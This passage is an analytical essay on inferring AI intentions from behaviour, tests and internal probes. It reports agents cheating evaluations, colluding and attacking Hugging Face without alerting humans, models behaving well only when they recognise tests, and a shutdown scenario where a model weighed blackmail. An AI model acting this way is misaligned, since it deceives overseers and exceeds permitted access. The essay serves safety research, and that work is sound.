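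This makes sense only given a false belief the agents held. They had already found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had. An observer who knew only that they wanted a high score would have predicted that they would submit those answers and stop. They acted on a mistaken belief, like the woman in the corridor who has not heard that the coffee machine has moved.

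The agents often recognised that they were not supposed to do this. The one Großmann quotes called the attack "outside intended scope" but decided to continue. Another concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should not take part. A third continued the attack but decided against actions that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

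It is hard to find a simple intentional model that would have predicted all this. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. An observer who expected the agents to behave like the helpful, law-abiding assistant users usually meet would have predicted that most would refuse.

Assuming that each agent wanted the highest possible score for itself does better. This correctly predicts a lot of cheating, but not that some agents would ruin their own chances in experiments that could benefit only the others. Many of these agents thought they had little left to lose, but one that still had a very large budget for its task was also persuaded to end its run. Loyalty to the group explains such sacrifices, but is not enough to predict what the group will try to do. We can explain most of what happened by combining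 the desire for a score, the false belief about the scoring, and loyalty to other agents, but only because we already know what happened.

An observer who expected the agents to repeat their past behaviour might have done better than any of these models. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal software store they were using to communicate, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. Anyone who knew this could reasonably have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would contact each other again and look for ways to cheat. Their attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict. Many of them had no clear idea how the attack would help, and joined hoping to find something useful.

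One of the investigators wrote Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even specialists in AI risk did not all expect an attack like this. A reader of the essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This simple model is plausible and would have predicted some of the broad direction of events, but it does not explain why an agent would sacrifice its own task for the other agents.

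The incident also counts against the forecast by Hägele and colleagues that capable AI systems are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hundreds of agents worked towards much the same unwanted end for several days. But the agents were not independent, since one agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others. Hägele and colleagues measured the consistency of systems working alone, and we cannot infer from the incident how consistent these agents would have been alone.

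### Intentions in hindsight

Großmann warns that people can easily reconstruct, after the event, what they intended an AI system to do. Unless they settle those intentions beforehand, they can describe almost any harmful result as unintended and blame it on misalignment. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, not by how it turned out.

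His example is an AI system that invents the transformer in 2000. By the standards and knowledge of that time, its developers might reasonably have considered it aligned. If transformers later did great harm to society, someone who judged only by results could call the same system misaligned, even though neither the system nor its developers' wishes had changed.

The warning also applies to the motives that observers attribute to AI agents. The 100 agents in METR's analysis had an average of 3.7 apparent motives each, so some combination of motives usually fits whatever an agent did. Observers could have credited the agents' honesty if they had reported their impossible tasks to OpenAI, or said that the agents only wanted a high score if they had submitted the answers they already had. An explanation that could have fit any of these outcomes would not have helped anyone prepare for the one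 that occurred.

Researchers can test METR's explanation in the same way as the explanations of shutdown resistance. OpenAI could repeat the test in a sealed environment and truthfully tell the agents that the scoring program looks only at their answers. If the agents attacked in the first test mainly to learn how to get past the scoring, most should now submit their answers and stop. If they mainly wanted access to more systems or to help one another, many should continue attacking. Researchers would need to write down these predictions before the test to avoid the problem of hindsight.

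METR could not run such a test on the model most involved in the attack, an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The investigators had no access to it, so they had to infer the agents' aims from records of what the agents had written and done. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

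## Checking an AI's intentions by watching what it does

People judge one another mostly by their words and actions, and developers who test an AI system before release rely on much the same evidence. This check works only if behaviour reveals intentions, or if developers don't need to know the intentions because they can run the system and see what happens.

### One behaviour, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out an agent's goal from its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that these methods cannot succeed without extra assumptions. They were considering machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the proof applies equally to people watching machines.

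They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p contains all the agent's skill, errors and biases, and turns R into a policy, π = p(R). An observer sees only π and has to work out p and R.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the given policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't exclude any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

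Suppose the woman in the corridor always walks to the coffee machine. At least three combinations of planner and reward function explain this:

| How she chooses | What she values | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | +1 for a step towards the coffee, −1 for a step away | Walks to the coffee |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for a step towards the coffee, +1 for a step away | Walks to the coffee |
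| Walks to the coffee whatever the rewards are | Nothing | Walks to the coffee |

The woman in the second row hates coffee and always chooses the worst action for avoiding it. Any agent's behaviour can also be explained by reversing both its reward and its planner in this way. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R). The same applies to the noisy-rational formula, where the probability of an action depends on β × V. Reversing the signs of both β and V leaves the product unchanged, so the formula still predicts that she steps towards the coffee 88% of the time.

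Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, and show that this doesn't pick out the right one:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
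2. Anyone who has the policy can write down a degenerate pair, such as the planner that ignores rewards, with a few more lines of code. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had a one-letter name.

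Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a real person is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is less secure, because the shortest description of a person's behaviour may well include her real goals and limitations. The sensible account would then be nearly as simple as the degenerate ones, though still no simpler than its opposite.

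Any of the three explanations in the table can predict behaviour that the policy already covers, but the choice between them matters if the planner changes. If the woman who hates coffee learned to choose better, she would head for the printer. Similarly, a shopping assistant that often recommends overpriced products may be serving the sellers, or it may be bad at comparing prices. Making it better at comparing prices would fix the problem if it is incompetent, but might help it serve the sellers more effectively if it is dishonest.

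The choice also matters for a machine meant to help the person it watches. Whatever the machine does, the person could have a goal that fits everything the machine has seen and by which the machine's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Adding assumptions or changing the environment

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals, but they say that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. For example, requiring β to be positive rules out the explanation that the woman hates coffee. Observing her could never justify this requirement, but few people would reject it.

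It is harder to decide which actions are mistakes. The noisy-rational formula assumes that mistakes are random, so it implies that people want to make the mistakes they keep repeating. If a man has tried to give up smoking for ten years and still smokes every day, the formula implies that he wants to smoke. Most people would give a more complicated explanation. People often agree in such judgements, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Assumptions that work for a colleague may work badly for a language model, because its mistakes need not resemble a person's.

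Another reply is to watch the agent in many environments. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing an agent's best policy in a wide enough range of environments determines its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward. In the corridor, swapping the machines would show whether the woman wants coffee or wants to reach the right-hand end. It would not show whether she loves coffee or hates it and always chooses the worst action, because she would go to the coffee machine in either case. Amin and Singh's result avoids this problem by assuming that the agent acts optimally. Varied environments can therefore reveal a lot about an agent's goals, but only if the observer assumes the agent has some competence.

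### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can predict on assumptions like these. In the basic version of their result, they assume that:

- the agent acts as if it had a world model, meaning a representation of what causes what in its surroundings;
- it chooses whichever decision best serves its goal according to that model;
- its model is correct about the effects of each decision in the training environment;
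- the observer knows the goal and can see how far each outcome achieves it.

The world model is only a way of describing the agent's behaviour, so nothing inside the agent has to look like one. Different world models can fit everything that happened in training but imply different decisions in a new situation. The observer therefore considers all the models that fit, and rules out a decision only if some other decision is better in every one of them.

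In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure affects recovery. The observer knows these facts from training:

| Patients' blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor | 60% | 33% | 33% |

A hospital now uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Everyone with good blood pressure recovered on B, so B seems the obvious choice. But the AI may believe that people with naturally good blood pressure differ in other ways from people who need a drug for it.

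The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. The AI must expect all of them to recover on B and half on A. Training didn't show what happens to the other 60% when a drug changes their blood pressure, so the AI may expect any share of them to recover, from none to all. Its expected recovery rate is therefore between 40% and 100% for B, and between 20% and 80% for A.

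These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. In the AI's view, B may be worse than A by up to 40 percentage points or better by up to 80. Bellot and colleagues show that either treatment could be better by constructing two world models that fit the training data exactly. In one, B cures 80% of the new patients and A cures 20%, while in the other, B cures 40% and A cures 80%.

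Prediction becomes possible when the new situation is closer to what the AI has encountered before. If 80% of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the AI would have to expect at least 80% to recover on B and at most 60% on A, so the observer could be sure that it would not choose A. With these rates, the observer can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the training patients had good blood pressure. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the ranges.

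In two cases, however, the bounds say nothing at all:

- **The change is unknown.** If the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training.
- **The goal is unknown.** The AI may be pursuing its own measure of health instead of recovery. If the observer has no idea how the two are related, either treatment might seem better to the AI by up to 100 points. Partial knowledge helps a little. If at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes by the AI's own measure, B can seem worse than A by at most 64 points.

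Bellot and colleagues also prove that an AI's behaviour cannot show whether it intends to be fair. By their definition, an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own world model, a person's prospects would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Whatever the AI does, its behaviour fits some world models that meet this condition and others that fall far short of it.

These results partly answer Shah's question about why an intentional model should work in situations where nobody has observed the system. If the agent is competent and enough of the new situation is familiar, an observer can sometimes prove that it will avoid a particular decision. But this is of limited use for checking alignment, because the bounds are tightest when the observer already knows the agent's goal, which is what someone checking alignment is trying to find out.

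These limits arise because observers can't tell from the medical AI's behaviour which world model it has. They have nothing to do with irreducibility, since anyone who had that world model could work out the AI's decision in a few seconds.

### Running the system instead

Park instead proposed running the agent in an exact copy of its environment, which requires no theory about its goals. In the comments on *The limited upside of interpretability*, he compared this to experiments on dangerous viruses in laboratories with the strictest containment. He suggested disconnecting the AI from outside networks and keeping it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can affect.

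Even if the copy is perfect, testers need a very large number of runs to detect rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.03%, and lower when p is higher. Testers who see no failures in 10,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.03%.

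A rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but testers can't establish that from 10,000 clean runs. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so they would need about 30 million to bring it down to one failure in ten million uses. The need for so many runs is one reason ARC has tried to estimate the probability of rare events without sampling.

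The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose an accounting agent handles 10,000 ordinary invoices without a mistake. In use, one task in a thousand involves closing the books at the end of the year, and the agent gets half of these wrong. It will fail about 5,000 times in ten million uses, and more tests with ordinary invoices would not reveal the problem, however many were run.

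The runs must also be independent. Agents that influence one another, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, may all fail together. Thousands of runs without a failure by separate agents would then be weak evidence about the risk of running them as a group.

### Tests that the system can recognise

Erik, the commenter who raised the AlphaZero example, objected that Park's method could not detect deception. He asked how testers could expose a deceptive model by experiment unless they let it attempt a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, a system that behaved well while it was weak or under observation begins to act against its developers because it now expects to succeed. Testers could try to fool the system with a false opportunity, but Erik saw big obstacles.

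Employers face the same difficulty with staff. Suppose a company leaves £50 on its bookkeeper's desk to test whether she would steal. If she plans to steal only when she can take enough to disappear, she will hand in the £50 every time. The company could give her control of a million pounds, but then she could steal it. Or it could give her a fake account showing the same amount, but that works only if she believes the account is real.

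Park's precautions make it harder to fool the system. A sandbox limits the harm a deceptive system can do during a test, but it may also give the system evidence that it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when an agent has this ability and testers can run only a finite number of tests, good behaviour in the tests does not establish that the agent is aligned. A misaligned agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test produces the same test results as an aligned one. Most earlier results about inferring hidden properties from behaviour assumed that the evaluation does not affect the behaviour.

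The paper also describes a way to produce a model that behaves differently when it is being evaluated. The method uses only supervised learning, the standard way of training a model on examples of the desired output, and doesn't require harmful material, adversarial prompts or an exceptionally capable model. Such behaviour can therefore arise without an elaborate plot, though this result doesn't show how often it arises in commercial systems.

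Evaluation awareness can make a run of clean tests badly misleading. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will mistake only about 100 of 10,000 tests for real situations, and there is a 37% chance that it will behave well in all 100. The testers would then report that it misbehaves at most 0.03% of the time. In ten million real uses, it would misbehave about 100,000 times if it took them all to be real.

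Testers who knew that only 100 runs had been informative would report an upper limit of about 3%, which is correct but not very reassuring. To make this correction, they need to know how many tests the system recognised. The system may mention some of them in its written reasoning, but it could also recognise a test without saying so.

A system that knows it is in a test may still misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a program to score their work, and they attacked partly because they had a false belief about how the scoring worked. A system's beliefs about a test can make its behaviour look worse as well as better. A serious failure in a test is stronger evidence than a clean record, because it at least shows that the system will do such a thing in some circumstances.

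Developers can monitor the system in ordinary use instead of running artificial tests. They then observe the situations that matter, but discover a failure only after it has had real consequences.

### Whether more intelligent systems are harder to predict

Some writers believe that these difficulties will get worse as AI systems become more intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in their essay *Pessimism about AI safety*, begin by arguing that alignment requires prediction. An obvious reply is that nobody needs to predict the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to know that it is trying to win. They answer that someone still has to find out what a system's goal is, and that this leads back to prediction on every account of what a goal is:

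- A goal may be a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they eat them. To know the goal, we would then already have to know the behaviour.
- A goal may be something that a system learns in training, but then its developers have to discover which goal it learned. If they train a robot to find a red square in a maze, it may learn to prefer red floors, and start painting the ground as soon as it gets hold of some red paint.
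- Engineers may build a goal directly into a system. They would then know what it was, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a technological fantasy for advanced AI.

Checking alignment does involve making a prediction. The complaint about the rabbits is too strong, though, because an observer can infer a goal from part of an agent's behaviour and use it to predict the rest. The robot in the maze is a better example of the problem, since an observer could attribute the wrong goal to it and still predict everything it did until it found the paint.

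They then argue that no simple procedure can predict whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out where they lead.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system's deliberation would lead to unsafe actions, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result in advance.
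3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

The first premise resembles Wolfram's suggestion that there is no faster way to find out what a person will decide than to let them decide. The premise is plausible for the exact result of a deliberation, but a safety check concerns only one feature of that result. A woman wondering how to deal with a noisy neighbour may not know what she will decide, but she can be practically certain that she won't poison him.

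Kuhn later published a shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, in which he left this argument out as inessential and relied on the halting problem instead. He acknowledged that the halting problem doesn't stop engineers from building reliable calculators. His remaining claim is that developers of a generally intelligent system bear the burden of proving that it is predictable, since nothing guarantees that it will be.

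*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a less intelligent observer cannot predict a more intelligent agent. The agent has a better model of the world, so the observer would have to reproduce its results using a worse model, which the essay calls a contradiction. But the observer needs to reproduce only as much of the agent's model as affects the question. Competence can even make someone easier to predict. Anyone with a calculator can predict the total a good bookkeeper will get for a column of figures, but predicting a bad bookkeeper's total requires knowing what mistakes she makes.

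*Belief in Intelligence* raises the same issue with an example from chess. A weak player trying to predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, can only guess what the best move is. He would make the same guesses for an ordinary grandmaster, so it is unclear what he is predicting when he says Kasparov is the better player. The natural answer is that he is predicting who will win.

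A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the probability of every bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. The reader says that knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's choices isn't enough to predict the result of his game without also knowing that he is trying to win. This is true if the probabilities are a weak player's guesses, which would be the same for Kasparov and his opponent. But someone who knew the exact probabilities of both players' moves in every position could calculate the odds of each result without knowing what either player wanted, so knowing the goal is useful because nobody has those probabilities.

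As a system becomes more capable, its actions may become harder to predict even as its results become easier to predict, as with AlphaZero. This counters the claim that intelligence makes systems unpredictable in every respect, but only if the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* also argues, more convincingly, that the observer has to know a system's goal more precisely as the system becomes more capable. The goal a system learns may leave out some things people value. A weak system pursuing such a goal may do little harm, but a stronger one is more likely to find extreme ways to achieve it that sacrifice whatever the goal omits.

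A simple route planner whose only goal is to save time will choose the fastest road. A planner that also has safety as a goal will often choose the same one. If both were capable enough to drive the car too, the one whose only goal was to save time might cut across a school playground. Someone who had only watched the simple planners choose roads might well not know which one would do this.

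## Checking intentions by looking inside a brain or a network

Park and Beth agreed that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from the brain alone. Neuroscientists have done so in a few very simple cases, and their method shows what a similar check on a neural network would need.

### Reading simple intentions from brain scans

In a 2007 experiment by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared seconds later, so until then the volunteers had an intention they could not act on. During this wait, a scanner measured blood flow in the brain, which rises where nerve cells are more active. The researchers trained a program on scans from trials where the volunteer's later answer revealed the choice, then had it guess the choice in other trials. Using activity near the front of the brain, the program guessed correctly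 about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and colleagues let volunteers press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They reported in 2008 that brain activity predicted the choice of button with about 60% accuracy up to ten seconds before the volunteers were aware of deciding. A choice between two equally likely buttons has one bit of uncertainty. A decoder that is right 60% of the time removes only about 0.03 bits of it, and one that is right 71% of the time removes about 0.13 bits.

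*Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* later extended the method to imagined movements. Researchers could detect which kind of movement volunteers were about to imagine, while controlling for eye movements and muscle activity in the hands. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* describes networks for intention that extend across the frontal, parietal and even temporal lobes.

These decoders could only distinguish between intentions that the researchers had chosen in advance, and the researchers had many scans for which they knew the right answer. Using such a decoder to check whether a bookkeeper plans to steal would require scans from times when she was known to be planning a theft and from times when she was known not to be.

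### The Human Brain Project as a warning

Park cited the Human Brain Project as the main evidence that examining internals would be slow. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, a shared computing platform for neuroscientists, but no working simulation of a human brain.

A commenter called Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, replied that this might simply reflect mismanagement and excessive optimism. The project's history partly supports this, since a mediation committee criticised its governance in 2015 and the project replaced its leadership. Erik pointed out that the brain modellers also seemed to want much finer predictions than interpretability researchers do. Haynes and colleagues predicted whether a volunteer was about to add or subtract without simulating the brain.

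The project's failure is therefore weak evidence that researchers can't answer narrow questions about a network. Park's argument about speed is stronger. Beren thought, and Park agreed, that neuroscience had advanced greatly in 20 years, but probably not at the pace that AI alignment would require if advanced systems arrived soon.

### Full access and what it allows

Beren expected networks to be much easier to study than brains, for these reasons:

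- Researchers know exactly how a network's units work and how they are connected.
- They know the learning rule and all the training data.
- They can read every weight and internal value at once, without error.
- They can change any internal value precisely and see what happens.
- They can repeat experiments on identical copies, whereas two mice have different brains and different histories.

A neuroscientist may train mice for months to get noisy readings from a tiny fraction of their brain cells, while an experiment on a network may take minutes. Park replied that easier access would speed up research only moderately, because it wouldn't remove irreducibility. But access to a network gives researchers much of what the brain modellers lacked.

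But access does not guarantee understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from an early games console. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only the game *Donkey Kong* from running. A neuroscientist might conclude that these transistors were specialised for that game, but they only performed basic operations that the game happened to need. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on language models as at a similar stage. Researchers can measure, copy and alter everything, and they have many intriguing results, but there is little agreement on a theory to organise them.

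A trained network may also have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but what it learns is contained in millions of weights. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to avoid ever losing. Nobody has a comparable list for Go, because any short list leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. Recognising objects similarly relies on many facts that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suspect that a network with human-level abilities has no compact description, and recommend studying how networks learn instead. They also doubt that a theory like the physics of gases could replace the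 details, because gas atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and retain effects from its whole life.

This is a conjecture, and a large network can have a compact description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) presents a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state. But this network is far simpler than one that recognises balloons.

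Even if Lillicrap and Kording are right, checking a network's intentions doesn't require describing everything it knows. An accountant's plan to steal from her company can be stated in one sentence, even though nobody could summarise her knowledge on one page. Beren and Erik argued that researchers could use detailed measurements to answer coarse questions, such as whether a model is deceptive. A short answer can still be hard to find, and Park expected deceptive intent to be scattered across a network's internals. Recent experiments have begun to test this.

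### Plans inside a game-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

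Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. One probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board.

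Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

They then altered the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal values to represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as its next move. The agent itself took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28–34% when they made random changes of similar size. When the route was for pushing a box, they succeeded in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

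The results show that researchers can use internal data to predict an agent's actions several moves ahead, without running the agent or the game any further. The predictions were imperfect, but they were more specific than we would expect from Park's argument. Sokoban is a favourable case, though. The researchers guessed correctly which concepts the network would use, and its internal layout matched the board. They also knew that the agent wanted the boxes on the targets, so they only had to find its plan.

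### Audits for hidden behaviour

To test whether auditors can find an unknown goal, researchers can train one into a model without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and another group of colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score models during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring programs rewarded this, and it concealed its reason from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams discovered the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Because the other teams had both, their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

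Teams of people can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI investigator to examine repeatedly. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and was trained not to confess to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

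| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus choosing the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

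Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points for models that had undergone the stronger training against confession. A sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal values into features that people can label, helped the investigator detect one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But choosing the first words of many replies worked in 15 of 16 attempts.

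Some failures came from how the investigator used the information. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering the models to be more honest made some admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

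At present, auditors often do better by working on a model's outputs than by reading its internals, much as Park expected. But the most successful tools do things that nobody can do with a person, such as choosing the first words of a suspect's answer, or having the suspect write the detective's questions to see what she expects. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour trained in deliberately may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training. A hidden behaviour also doesn't always reflect a hidden intention, since a model that favours Russian interests may be pursuing a goal or repeating a habit.

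### Testing a deception detector

Many researchers hope to detect deception with the kind of probe that revealed plans in Sokoban. They record a language model's internal activations during honest and deceptive answers, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such a probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in their tests when they set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

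Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, a million replies would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Developers could still use the probe to choose which replies to examine further.

The test scores also depend on the researchers knowing which answers were deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They identify three ways in which an apparent example may be something else:

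- **It may be a reflex.** An opossum plays dead without reasoning about what its predator believes. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model may have been trying to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it had simply acquired a habit.
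- **It may be role-play.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to play an agent guarding secret documents, assured the president that they were safe although its instructions implied a breach. A standard test would count this as dishonest. But the model also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story, and it almost always drops such roles when told to stop role-playing.
- **The prompt may have changed what the model believes.** When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini went on saying so even when the researchers tried to get it to drop the role. If it believed this, it was mistaken and not lying.

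Researchers can test these explanations by changing the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when its owner clearly doubts that it needs to go out, that suggests a habit. This test is harder to run on a language model, because a new prompt may change its beliefs or start a new role-play.

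Smith and colleagues also consider detecting any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making it. Examples of such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which retests eight earlier probes, notes that some probes described as deception probes learned from examples that in effect made them lie detectors. A lie detector may flag a model that is playing a villain, but miss a salesman who misleads a customer using only true statements.

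The same problem limited the brain decoders. Haynes and colleagues could check each prediction against the volunteer's answer, but nobody has a similar record of a language model's true intentions. A deception probe might work well on serious, strategic deception, but researchers can't yet show that it does.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that does not need labelled examples of deception, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how small changes in a model's internal values affect its present and later words, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. They use these averages to convert the internal values at any point into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them.

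J-space is Anthropic's name for the internal patterns in Claude that correspond to a few words at a time. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked this space, Claude could still talk normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

One experiment used a fictional scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As it read them, "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" appeared in the list, followed by "threat" and "survival". The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the patterns for words associated with tests, such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of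 180 runs (7%).

Erik imagined almost exactly this experiment in 2022. In his version, researchers find the computation by which an AI checks whether it is in a test, change its result, and see the AI behave quite differently. He called this picture unrealistically optimistic. The real experiment is the best answer so far to the problem of tests that a system can recognise. We can't infer from it how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use, because removing these patterns puts the model in an unusual state.

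An observer could also easily misread the list. "Blackmail" appeared before a response in which the model did not attempt it. The word may have meant that the model was considering blackmail, or only that it had recognised an opportunity for it.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model that tended to add chocolate to recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in the lists of a similar model without the hidden objective. In another model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared when it began to answer ordinary requests for code.

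These words give an auditor a useful lead, but they may reflect what a model has read about itself more than what it intends. In the cheating model, they were already common after it had read documents describing the cheating, before it had practised any. The method also works mainly for concepts that a single token can express. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

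### Written reasoning as evidence

The simplest way to learn what a model is thinking may be to read what it writes before it answers. METR used such text to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), whenever a model succeeds in a harmful action that requires reasoning, a monitor needs the incriminating part of that reasoning to appear in the text in a form it can read. The text does not have to fully explain how the model reached its decision.

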